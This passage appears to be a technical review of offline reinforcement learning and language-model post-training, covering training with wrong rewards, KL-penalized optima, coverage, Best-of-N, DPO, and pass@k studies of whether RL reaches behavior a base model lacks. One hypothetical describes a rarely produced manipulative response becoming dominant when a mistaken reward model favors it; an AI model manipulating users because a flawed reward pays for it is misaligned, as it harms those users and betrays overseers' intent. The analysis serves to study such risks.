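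Jeen and colleagues also trained zero-shot agents on logs from agents that had pursued a single task, then tested the zero-shot agents on that same task. The ordinary agent reached 10% of the score of a pessimistic algorithm trained with the rewards, and the conservative agent reached about 68%. So even when a log contains the wanted behavior, learning it can be much harder without rewards.

Further training did not easily make up for poor pretraining data. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, took agents pretrained on 100,000 records of random movement and trained them further on a full exploratory log. After 250,000 training steps, they were no better than agents trained on that log from scratch. When agents instead continued training on 250,000 steps of their own experience, none of the methods consistently improved on its pretrained score. These results may reflect the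 fine-tuning methods of 2024 more than the effects of pretraining, since good data was available in the first test and training from scratch could use it.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

All these experiments eventually give the agent a correct reward, but offline learners can sometimes do well even with a wrong one. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) considered a robot with a few scored attempts at a task, such as cutting an onion, and a large log of other, unscored activity. They gave every unscored record a reward of zero, the lowest possible. This often worked better than training a separate model to guess the missing rewards.

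In their analysis, false zeros bias the learner, but the extra records reduce the error from having too little data because they show where actions lead. The bias grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the error from scarce data grows with the square of that length, so using the unscored records is more likely to help on long tasks. The method also does well if the unscored behavior was poor, because zero is then nearly right. It can do harm if the unscored log isn't much larger than the scored one.

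Yu and colleagues still had some correct rewards, but Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed, which makes the best behavior look worst. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms.

The table shows results for one pessimistic algorithm, ATAC, on two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Hopper has one leg and can fall over. HalfCheetah runs, and its recordings never end early. A score near 0 corresponds to random movement and a score near 100 to expert performance.

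| Robot and source of the log | Behavior cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained agent | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many stages of training | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained agent | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained agent and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
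| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

In the first row, all three wrong rewards gave better results than the true one. The half-trained agent that produced this row's log stayed upright for an average of 457 of a possible 1,000 steps. Agents trained on the log with reversed rewards stayed upright for 998.

Two choices by Li and colleagues helped these agents. First, they removed the moments of falling from the Hopper logs before training with wrong rewards. For a log of random movement, this explains much of the gain. Agents trained with the true reward scored 5.6 with the falls included and 18.8 without them, while those trained with wrong rewards scored between 18.4 and 30.5. For the half-trained agent's log, removing the falls raised the true-reward score only from 84.8 to 88.1. Second, they tried up to four strengths of pessimism for each log and each kind of label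 and kept the one that scored best on the true reward, so the true reward still had some influence on agents trained without it.

The effect also didn't hold for every algorithm. CQL, another popular offline algorithm, was trained on a log from a half-trained walking robot. It scored 81.4 with the true rewards and 2.0 when they were replaced with zeros.

### Staying where the records are

Li and colleagues explain the result with a small grid world in which the true reward is +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. They recorded a set of flawed attempts, each of which ended when the agent touched the lava or reached the time limit. An agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the longest recorded paths were the ones that reached it.

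The pessimistic algorithm trained on this log penalizes actions with few records, as is usual, but also starts every state at the lowest possible value. A path that breaks off early keeps that value because there is no later data to raise it. With each of the three wrong rewards, the algorithm learned the same policy, which reached the key. Behavior cloning failed because it copied the flawed attempts.

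The same reasoning applies to Hopper with reversed rewards. Suppose the robot gets −1 for every step it stays upright, and γ is 0.99. Staying upright forever then totals −100. Falling at once would end the penalties with a total near 0, so an agent that knew this would fall as soon as it could. But the log contains no falls, so a pessimistic agent has to assume that falling leads to something bad. If it assumes −2 per step after a fall, falling totals −200 and staying upright is better.

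Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, though it involves no fear and no wish to survive. It is equivalent to a constraint that nobody wrote into the algorithm. Let r̃ be the reward in the labels, right or wrong, and let c(s, a) be 1 if the log never shows action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The agent approximately solves this problem:

maximize V_r̃(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

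V_r̃(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns according to the labels, and V_c(π) is the discounted number of steps it takes outside the data. The constraint applies to the whole future, so choosing a recorded action at every step isn't enough, because that action may lead to a state with no recorded actions.

Pessimism produces the constraint because the agent has to do well under every reward that matches the labels inside the log, however low that reward is outside the log. One such reward is r̃ − λc, which subtracts a large number λ for each step outside the log. A policy can do well under this reward only if it almost never leaves the log. Li and colleagues prove that several existing algorithms have this property, including the pessimistic one that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyzed. Their proofs don't cover CQL.

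### When the data can stand in for the reward

Staying within the log is only useful if the behavior there is good. Li and colleagues make this exact with a definition of positive data bias. Let r be the true reward, π* the best policy under it, and R̃ a set of rewards that might be in the labels. R̃ need not include the true one. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for this set if, for every δ ≥ 0,

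max over r̃ in R̃ and over π in Π(r̃, δ) of [V_r(π*) − V_r(π)] ≤ ε + O(δ)

Π(r̃, δ) is the set of policies that solve the constrained problem to within an error of δ. ε is the true loss in the worst case, when the labels are the most misleading in the set and the agent's policy is the worst one that fits them. If ε is 0, the bias is infinite and the labels don't matter.

Suppose a log contains only three courses of action, with true values of 10, 9.5 and 9. An agent that stays within the log loses at most 1 whatever the labels are, so ε is 1. Adding records of a fourth course worth 2 raises ε to 8.

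The main theorem combines this definition with the constraint. It assumes single-policy coverage of the best policy, enough pessimism and some technical conditions. Then, with high probability, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι)

and its probability of having left the data, averaged over time with the discount, is at most ι. The error ι shrinks toward zero as the log grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The proof has two steps. Pessimism puts π̂ among the near-solutions of the constrained problem, and the definition limits how much any of those can lose.

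Li and colleagues identify several ways a log can have a positive bias. In the grid world and for Hopper, longer recordings show better behavior because failures end early. A log that comes entirely from an optimal policy is also positively biased, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data. This explains why wrong rewards did so little harm on the expert log in the table. But if the expert takes a terrible action even once in a thousand steps, that action is in the log too, and a misleading reward can favor it. Plain imitation would still do well, since it would copy the mistake just as rarely.

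The people who make a log can also create the bias, perhaps without noticing. Li and colleagues tested 15 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. They marked each successful recording as ending in a state that lasts forever, while failed recordings timed out after 500 steps. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 92% of the time with reversed rewards and 82% with true ones, compared with 58% for behavior cloning. In the original version of these tasks, successes and failures all run for 500 steps, so the data would generally not have this bias.

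### Selected data can help or do harm

A developer can use this on purpose. Li and colleagues took 16 logs from robots that sometimes did unsafe things, such as entering a hazard, and deleted every record with a safety penalty. They then trained ATAC on the rest, with no instruction about safety. Its penalties stayed within the limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialized safety algorithm for each task, trained on the full log, stayed within the limit on 7. Filtering worked badly for tasks that involved moving in circles, where ATAC's penalties were about three to six times the limit.

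The same constraint can make an agent choose badly even when its reward is correct. If a bank's officers never lent to people from one district, a pessimistic agent trained on the bank's records will assume the worst about those loans and refuse them too, even if it has an accurate reward for loans that customers repay. A more accurate reward wouldn't help, because the records contain no loans to that district to apply it to, and the agent can't collect new data. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in data can persist in this way and that relabeling doesn't easily correct them, although they didn't run an experiment on it.

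More varied data raises the best value an agent can reach, but it also raises the loss that misleading labels can cause. In the example with three courses of action, suppose the new course is worth 12 instead of 2. The best reachable value rises from 10 to 12, and the possible loss from misleading labels rises from 1 to 3. The Hopper results follow this pattern. When Li and colleagues switched from the half-trained agent's log to the more varied one, the score with the true reward rose from 84.8 to 101.5, and the score with the reversed reward fell from 91.5 to 48.1.

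This seems to contradict Yarats and colleagues, who found that variety made a log useful, but they always supplied the correct reward for each new task. A varied log then gives the agent more to choose from, whereas a narrow log of good behavior limits the damage if the reward may be wrong. A developer who wants a system to accept many later goals and also to behave well under a badly chosen one can't get the most of both from the same data.

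### What this means for language models

Li and colleagues ran no experiments on language models, and their theorem doesn't apply to pretraining, which has no reward to maximize and no pessimism. If a forum moderator locks abusive threads, the threads are cut short, as the failed attempts were by the lava. A pessimistic agent would avoid those threads because they end early, but a model that predicts text learns to write the abuse about as often as it occurs in the data, up to the point where the moderator stepped in.

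Wrong rewards can have little effect even without pessimism. One of the five algorithms, the decision transformer, predicts the next action from the recent history and a requested total reward, much as a language model predicts the next token. On HalfCheetah's mixed log, its scores stayed between 78.3 and 81.1 whatever the reward labels were, perhaps because it doesn't explicitly maximize reward. But it improved less on the behavior in its data. On the log of Hopper's half-trained agent, it scored about 63, while ATAC scored between 85 and 94.

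Web text contains at least a little of almost every kind of conduct, so a rule limiting an agent to behavior found in the data would also forbid very little. The same problem arises with the log of the expert who occasionally does something terrible.

The KL penalty in post-training is a closer counterpart to pessimism. It could protect good habits from a mistaken reward, but it could also preserve bad habits that a correct reward would remove. This bias would be limited, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Reinforcement learning on a language model also scores responses that the model has just written, so the model can reach situations where the reward is wrong. Li and colleagues note that a learner that explores needs a reward that is correct everywhere it might go, while an offline learner needs one that is correct only within its data.

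They also suggest that a system might learn not to produce hateful speech without anyone first collecting examples of it. Their evidence comes from pessimistic agents, which treat whatever is missing from the log as dangerous. A language model trained on filtered text has no such rule. It has had little training in predicting the missing material, and its response when a user raises the subject depends on how it generalizes from the rest of its training data.

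## How much probability a language model must already give to a behavior

Reinforcement learning lets a language model try responses that its training data lack, but the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the base model. For given rewards, the best possible model under this penalty has an exact formula, which shows how much a behavior's starting probability matters.

### The best result under a penalty

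Written out for a single prompt, the penalized objective is

Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the base model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The solution takes three steps:

1. Give each response the weight w(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Since r(y) is the same as β · ln exp(r(y)/β), the objective equals −β · Σ_y π(y) · ln(π(y) / w(y)).
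2. Let Z be the sum of all the weights, and let π*(y) = w(y)/Z, which turns the weights into probabilities. The objective becomes β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
3. Z doesn't depend on π. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same. So the maximum is at π = π*.

The best new probability of a response is therefore its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that everything adds up to 1:

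π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In the business plan example, response A praises the plan, B adds "some risks", C explains the license problem, and D also estimates the chance that it sinks the plan. Suppose their rewards are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. At β = 0.2, the formula multiplies A's base probability by 1, B's by about 12, and C's and D's by about 148. The weights are 0.9, 1.206, 0.148 and 0, and they add up to 2.254. Dividing by that sum gives the third row of this table:

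| Penalty strength β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.000002 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0 |

At β = 0.2, C is 66 times as likely as before, but the model still gives it in only about one in 15 conversations. At β = 0.1, C is the most common response. D has the same reward as C, but its probability stays at zero at every value of β because any multiple of zero is zero.

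The formula also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two responses with the same reward. If the base model words C curtly nine times out of ten and the reward doesn't depend on tone, the optimal model also words C curtly nine times out of ten. This bias toward the starting point persists however weak the penalty is.

Making a rare response common takes a surprisingly small change in the penalty weight β. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. To raise that response's probability to one half, β has to be about 0.14 if the probability starts at one in a thousand, 0.07 if it starts at one in a million, and 0.014 if it starts at one in 10³⁰. In principle, then, a developer can make up for extreme rarity by weakening the penalty. The harder problem is that the model has to produce the response during training before the response can be rewarded.

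### From zero to very small

D's probability of exactly zero is a simplification, because real language models turn the score s of each token into a probability with the softmax function:

probability of token i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a nonzero probability. The exceptions are special cases, such as when a computer rounds a tiny probability down to zero or a developer sets the program to ignore the least likely tokens. Otherwise the model's support contains every possible text, including D.

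A response can have a nonzero probability and still be too unlikely to sample in practice. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. At a billion attempts per second, producing it once would take about 40 trillion years on average.

A behavior is usually much more probable than any single text, however, because there are many ways to word it. If there are 10¹⁸ ways to explain the license problem and each has a probability of 10⁻²¹, the model explains it once in a thousand conversations. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all the optimal responses to a prompt. The reciprocal of that sum is the expected number of attempts until one of them appears, which is 1,000 for the business plan. The paper measures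 response coverage by averaging this number over prompts.

Whether a base model gives a behavior too little probability depends on how that probability changes with the length of the response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, count a correct response as within the base model's support if its probability shrinks no faster than some fixed power of the length. It is outside the support if the model does hardly better than picking tokens at random, in which case the probability shrinks exponentially. With ten possible tokens and a length of 20, random picking produces the correct response an average of once in 10²⁰ attempts. A behavior outside the support in this sense is possible in theory, but producing it would take more attempts than any training run could make.

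### The coverage profile

An average over prompts can mislead. If 99 prompts need two attempts each and one needs a million, the average is about 10,000, which describes none of them. Chen and colleagues use a whole curve instead, the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

Here π̂ is the pretrained model, π is the desired behavior, x is a random prompt, and y is a response to x drawn from π. The profile is the share of responses from π that the model produces at most 1/N times as often as π does, so a low value means good coverage.

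Suppose the wanted assistant gives C 90% of the time and D 10% of the time. The ratio for C is 0.9/0.001 = 900, and the ratio for D is infinite because the model gives D zero probability. The profile is 1 for N up to 900, because the model underproduces both C and D by at least a factor of N. Above 900, the profile stays at 0.1, because only D is still underproduced by that much.

The profile is closely tied to Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove two results about it for rewards between 0 and 1:

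- If Cov_M is at most one half, then drawing 2M · ln(1/ε) responses or more gets within Cov_M + ε of the wanted behavior's average reward.
- For any N, there is some reward for which Best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N.

Good coverage is enough for Best-of-N to succeed, and without it, the method fails for at least one reward. If the wanted assistant always gives C, the profile is zero above N = 1,000, and the first result guarantees an average reward of at least 0.95 with about 6,000 attempts. By direct calculation, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing C. If only D earned a reward, no number of attempts would help.

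Developers usually judge pretraining by its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(probability) over the text the model has to predict. A lower loss doesn't always mean better coverage. Imagine two models and one good response per prompt:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good response | 0.1 on every prompt | 0.9 on 90% of prompts, one in a million on the rest |
| Average loss | 2.30 | 1.48 |
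| Success with 1 attempt | 10% | 81% |
| Success with 50 attempts | 99.5% | 90% |

Model 2 has the better loss even though it almost always fails on a tenth of the prompts, because the loss averages over all prompts. The profile at N = 50 counts only the prompts that 50 attempts are unlikely to solve.

Chen and colleagues observed this in small networks trained to write paths through graphs. The example paths followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The networks couldn't detect which rule applied to a given graph. Their average fit to the data kept improving, but coverage peaked midway through training and then fell, as the networks got better at the common rule and worse at the rare one. For large N, the success rate of Best-of-N followed coverage more closely than it followed average fit.

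Their second experiment varied the length of the paths. The gap between model and data grew in proportion to length, while coverage stayed about the same. This happened because about 6% of the graphs were too hard for the network to learn. Each additional step on such a graph adds to the loss, but the coverage profile counts a missed response only once, however long it is.

These experiments didn't involve values, but candid replies to bad business plans could be like the rare rule. If so, more pretraining could make candor harder to find even as it lowers the loss.

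### What the search costs

Best-of-N is a crude way to search, and a more sophisticated learning algorithm might do better. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes the data an algorithm needs, measured by how many responses a person or program has to score, from the computation it needs, measured by how many responses the model has to generate.

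They measure the base model with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between a response's probability under the penalized optimum and its probability under the base model:

C_cov = max over all x and y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

It has the same form as the concentrability coefficient, with a model in place of a dataset. Leaving out constants, the number of generated responses in the worst case is at least

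min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

where R_max is the largest possible reward. For the business plan at β = 0.2, C_cov is the ratio for C, about 66, and exp(1/0.2) is about 148. At β = 0.1, the two figures are about 586 and 22,000. The coverage coefficient can never exceed the exponential, so the latter acts as a ceiling. Under a strong penalty, the optimum is close to the base model and therefore cheap to reach.

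These figures only illustrate the scale, since anyone can search four responses by hand. The exact theorem is also weaker than the short formula. When R_max is 1, it replaces the exponential with exp(1/(2β)), which is about 12 at β = 0.2. It also assumes that the rewards depend on enough features. A low coefficient doesn't mean the best behavior is attainable. D adds nothing to the coefficient because the penalized optimum never uses D.

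In the proof, a learner must find one excellent response among a huge number of others. The model hardly ever writes that response unless its parameters already point almost exactly toward it. The learner can either try parameter settings blindly, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of features, or sample from the base model about C_cov times.

The number of scored responses needed need not depend on coverage. If d features determine the reward, a known method needs on the order of d² · ln(1/δ) / ε² scored responses to get within ε of the optimum with a failure probability of δ. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that also keeps computation close to the lower bound. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model, but asks for scores only when a pair differs enough from those already scored. If the model generates a thousand near-copies of A, the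 algorithm therefore requests very few scores for them. A few scores may be enough to learn that candor about the license is good, even though the model still needs hundreds of attempts to write a candid reply.

Feedback during a response can reduce the number of attempts needed. A combination lock with 20 digits has 10²⁰ settings, but if it clicks at each correct digit, 200 tries are enough. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a similar result for rewards that arrive after every token. With k possible tokens and a response of length N, the worst-case number of reward queries drops from the order of k^N to the order of N · k. Foster and colleagues show that, under an extra assumption, the computation needed can depend on the largest ratio for a single token, which can be 2 even when the ratio for a 20-token response is over a million.

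It is unclear how much rewarding partial responses helps with values. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting, each prompt has one correct response, and the reward depends on whether the text so far matches it. But the first few words of a reply don't show whether the whole reply will be kind.

Without such feedback, they find a "base model barrier". Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least 1% on 95% of prompts and does no better than random guessing on the rest. Reward training can bring the error down to about 5% with a reasonable number of queries, but going much lower can take a number that grows exponentially with the length of the response. They prove that this barrier holds in the worst case for any algorithm that learns from rewards on complete responses.

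### Good coverage can get worse during training

Best-of-N always samples from the base model, but in reinforcement learning the model changes as it learns. Huang and colleagues prove that policy gradient, the simplest method, can make an optimal response exponentially rare even when the base model needs at most six attempts on average to give one. They call this coverage collapse. The response later becomes more common again, and the average reward rises throughout training. A KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal result has a noticeable effect only after the response has become rare.

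The business plan shows how this happens. If the model has a separate score for each response, one step of policy gradient changes the score of response y in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

The first factor is the response's current probability, so a common response that is slightly better than average can get a bigger push than a rare one that is much better. At the start, the average reward is about 0.05, and the push is 0.044 for B and 0.00095 for C. With no penalty and very small steps, training first replaces A with B. The average reward climbs to almost 0.5 while the probability of C falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12,000. C eventually replaces B because the exact calculation includes every response. Real training uses only a small sample of responses at each step and could easily stop at B.

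Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep a strong penalty but reset its reference point. After each round of training, the latest model replaces the base model in the KL term. If every round reaches its optimum, the probabilities after t rounds are proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(t · r(y)/β)

Two rounds at β = 0.2 therefore give the same result as one round at β = 0.1, and four rounds give C a probability of 0.996. In each round, training only has to reach a nearby target, and the model gives optimal responses more often after every round.

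Resetting removes the pull toward the base model, but training still starts from that model, so rarer behaviors can still take more samples to learn. For a simplified version of a standard algorithm, the number of samples needed to guarantee success grows in proportion to the base model's response coverage, a measure that is larger when the desired responses are rarer. A behavior that is ten times rarer therefore needs up to ten times as many samples. D's probability stays at zero after any number of rounds.

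### Responses that no preference pair contains

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of response pairs, without sampling new responses from the model. In theory it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs better coverage than reinforcement learning does to reach that optimum.

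DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) stays below some limit for every possible policy π. The reference model must therefore give every possible response at least some minimum probability. For online training, in which the model writes responses and a reward model scores them, it is enough for the ratio to stay below a limit for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference model.

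The difference comes from where each method applies the penalty. DPO's loss depends only on comparisons between responses in the data. Suppose the pairs include A, B and C but not D. If the implied rewards of A, B and C are all 0.02 below their optimal values at β = 0.2, their probabilities are about 10% too low. The loss doesn't change, because the differences between their rewards are the same. The probability they lose can go to D or to gibberish.

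In online training, the penalty applies to what the model writes, so a model that starts to favor a response the reference model almost never gives is penalized immediately. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the trained model's KL distance from the reference model is at most 2R′/β, where β is the weight on the penalty.

They also tested a hybrid that uses DPO on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on the model's own fresh responses. On a task of summarizing online posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 chose the hybrid's summaries in 50.5% of comparisons, compared with 44.4% for plain DPO. The KL distance from the reference model was 49 for the hybrid and 69 for plain DPO.

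Training can predictably favor a response outside the data. Song and colleagues consider a reference model that gives each of three responses a probability of one third, with features that put the second response halfway between the first and the third. The preference pairs contain only the first two, and if the second keeps winning, training raises scores in the direction that runs from the first response to the third. Once the gap in score between neighbors reaches 2, the third response has a probability of 87%, while the second has dropped to 12% despite winning every comparison.

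Training a real network to prefer C over B could also make D more likely, before the model has ever written D, because D has a lot in common with C. Whether this happens depends on how the network represents C and D, and the network may not learn the intended direction.

### From coverage to a limit on values

These results support an argument that pretraining data limit the values an AI system can acquire:

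1. A model has a value, in the sense used here, only if it gives responses that express the value reliably where they matter.
2. Reward training can reinforce such responses only once the model has produced them.
3. At the start of training, the base model determines how often that happens.
4. The base model's probabilities reflect its training data.
5. Developers can afford only a limited number of attempts.
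6. So if the pretraining data contain too little of some behavior, reward training can't produce the corresponding value within the budget.

Chen and colleagues prove a precise version of the fourth premise, that a model's coverage of a task depends on how well the data cover the task and how well the model covers the data. For example, if responses in the data succeed 10% of the time, a gap of ε between model and data becomes a failure rate of up to about 10ε. They assume that the data cover the task and see little hope for next-token prediction otherwise.

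Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only that unlikely behaviors take many attempts to produce, because softmax models give almost nothing a probability of exactly zero. Kindness and honesty are common in ordinary text, so a model can probably produce them within a few attempts. Behaving well throughout a long task is harder. If a model behaves well at each of 50 steps with a probability of 0.8, it behaves well throughout about once in 70,000 attempts.

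The second premise is the weakest, because developers can write a response themselves instead of waiting for the model to produce it. A demonstration of C changes C's score by an amount proportional to 1 − π(C), or 0.999, whereas the first step of policy gradient changes it in proportion to 0.00095. The demonstration's effect is about a thousand times larger because C is rare. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model, the number of demonstrations needed barely depends on the length of the response, while the number of reward queries can grow exponentially with it.

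Demonstrations also change the reference model, which Song and colleagues note has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. Suppose midtraining and fine-tuning raise C to 5% and D to 1%, leaving A at 84% and B at 10%. The optimum of reward training at β = 0.2 is then about 68% for C and 14% for D. The limit now depends on all the training before reward training, including but not only pretraining on ordinary text. Demonstrations don't help with behavior that nobody knows how to demonstrate, or with situations that no developer thought of.

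A developer can also weaken the penalty or reset the reference. This removes most of the pull toward the base model, but training must still find the desired behavior by sampling, and the developer must trust the reward more. Suppose a fifth response, E, manipulates the user, and the base model gives it a probability of one in a million, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 2. At β = 0.2, the optimum gives E a probability of about 1%. At β = 0.1, it gives E about 93%. E's rarity offers some protection, because training would take about a million attempts to come across it, as it would for a good response that was equally rare.

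The theorems rest on strong simplifications. Most of them describe a network in which only the last layer learns, so they leave out much of what training can change. The lower bounds concern worst cases, and the one from Foster and colleagues needs only a single prompt. They also assume that accurate scores are available on request, which is realistic for a math problem with a known answer but much less so for tact. The link between coverage and reinforcement learning is partly inferred from Best-of-N. Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are still unclear, so we need experiments to find out whether it reaches behavior that the base model almost never produces.

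## Whether reinforcement learning reaches behavior the base model lacks

Since 2025, researchers have run many such experiments, mostly on mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. A correct response gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares the rewards of several responses to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every response is wrong.

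Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning only amplifies behavior, making common what the base model already did occasionally. Others report expansion, where the trained model does things the base model practically never did.

### Many attempts instead of one

To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what a model does occasionally as well as what it usually does. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A made-up set of ten problems shows how a model can improve greatly on single attempts and still end up solving fewer problems:

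| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 5% on all ten problems | 90% on five problems, 0 on the other five |
| pass@1 | 5% | 45% |
| pass@10 | 40% | 50% |
| pass@100 | 99% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models caught up when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, and overtook them when allowed more. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell as training went on.

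A model given hundreds of attempts at a math problem may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid solution. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

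Yue et al. (2025) conclude that the base model bounds what current reinforcement learning methods can reach, though they suggest that better exploration might change this. They also found that training a small Qwen model on long solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did widen its reach, raising its pass@k for every k they tested.

Averages can hide changes in which problems a model solves, so *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question. One comparison tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters before and after an unusually long course of reinforcement learning, allowing each version between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the task. Of 3,404 questions, both versions solved 2,388, only the trained version solved another 48, and only the earlier version solved another 175.

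Some of these changes are due to chance. If both versions solve a question once in 1,024 attempts on average, and each gets 1,024 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the trained version succeeds and the same chance that only the earlier one does. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain why losses were 3.6 times as common as gains. A model with 14 billion parameters gained 16 questions and lost 23, which is a small difference.

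Amplification can still be very useful. On a hard graph-coloring task, the long training raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, although both versions solved every problem given 2,048 attempts. These counts also can't establish a hard limit, because a model that fails 8,192 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,700.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a trained model's skill was already in its base model. On 120 competition problems, reinforcement learning had raised a Qwen model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered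 about a third of the gain. Each replaced token affects everything that follows it, so a few can redirect a long solution, but the base model still wrote the rest.

### Pretraining data that the researchers chose

Researchers who start from a Qwen model can't check what it learned in pretraining, because its developers haven't disclosed all the data. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own small models instead. Their data included up to three collections of solved math problems, each with a recognizable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, in two different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language.

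After pretraining, the models wrote in a mixture of formats. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to grade-school problems in any format. Within one pass over the problems, nearly all responses used the same format.

The pretraining data affected which solution format a model used after reinforcement learning. One model was pretrained on one pass of TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1. At first, 62% of its solutions were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% were in the TinyGSM format, but it ended up using the TinyGSM format almost exclusively, which gave more correct answers. Another model was pretrained on eight passes of OpenMathInstruct1. It began with a similar split, and its TinyGSM solutions were also more accurate, but it ended up with the OpenMathInstruct1 format and a lower final score.

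Reinforcement learning left the second model with the less accurate of two formats it already used, even though the reward favored the more accurate one. This bias came from the pretraining data, since the other model learned the more accurate format from the same rewards. The result was an exception, as most runs ended with the more accurate format. The models in this comparison had only 150 million parameters, and models with 1 billion parameters tended to use ordinary language.

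It isn't clear whether a KL penalty helps preserve variety. Zhao and colleagues found that a penalty ten times as strong preserved some of the ordinary-language solutions and kept pass@64 stable. Yue and colleagues found that pass@128 was much lower with a small penalty than with none.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed the starting probability directly. They rewarded models for producing one exact line from a film, after fine-tuning some of them to produce it more often and others to avoid it. The table shows how often some of the models produced the line before and after reinforcement learning:

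| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned on the line | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the line | 42.8% | 100% |

Every model that the researchers had fine-tuned to avoid the line stayed at zero. Size didn't make up for a missing behavior, since the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model failed completely while a much smaller one with some training in the behavior succeeded.

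These models earned a reward only for the complete line. When Clay and colleagues instead gave higher rewards for closer matches, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. The effect was larger on a competition math problem that a Qwen model initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%, while partial credit for five steps of the solution raised it to 92.2%. But the researchers had to know those steps in advance, and they tested the model on the same problem they had trained it on.

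### Puzzles that no attempt had solved

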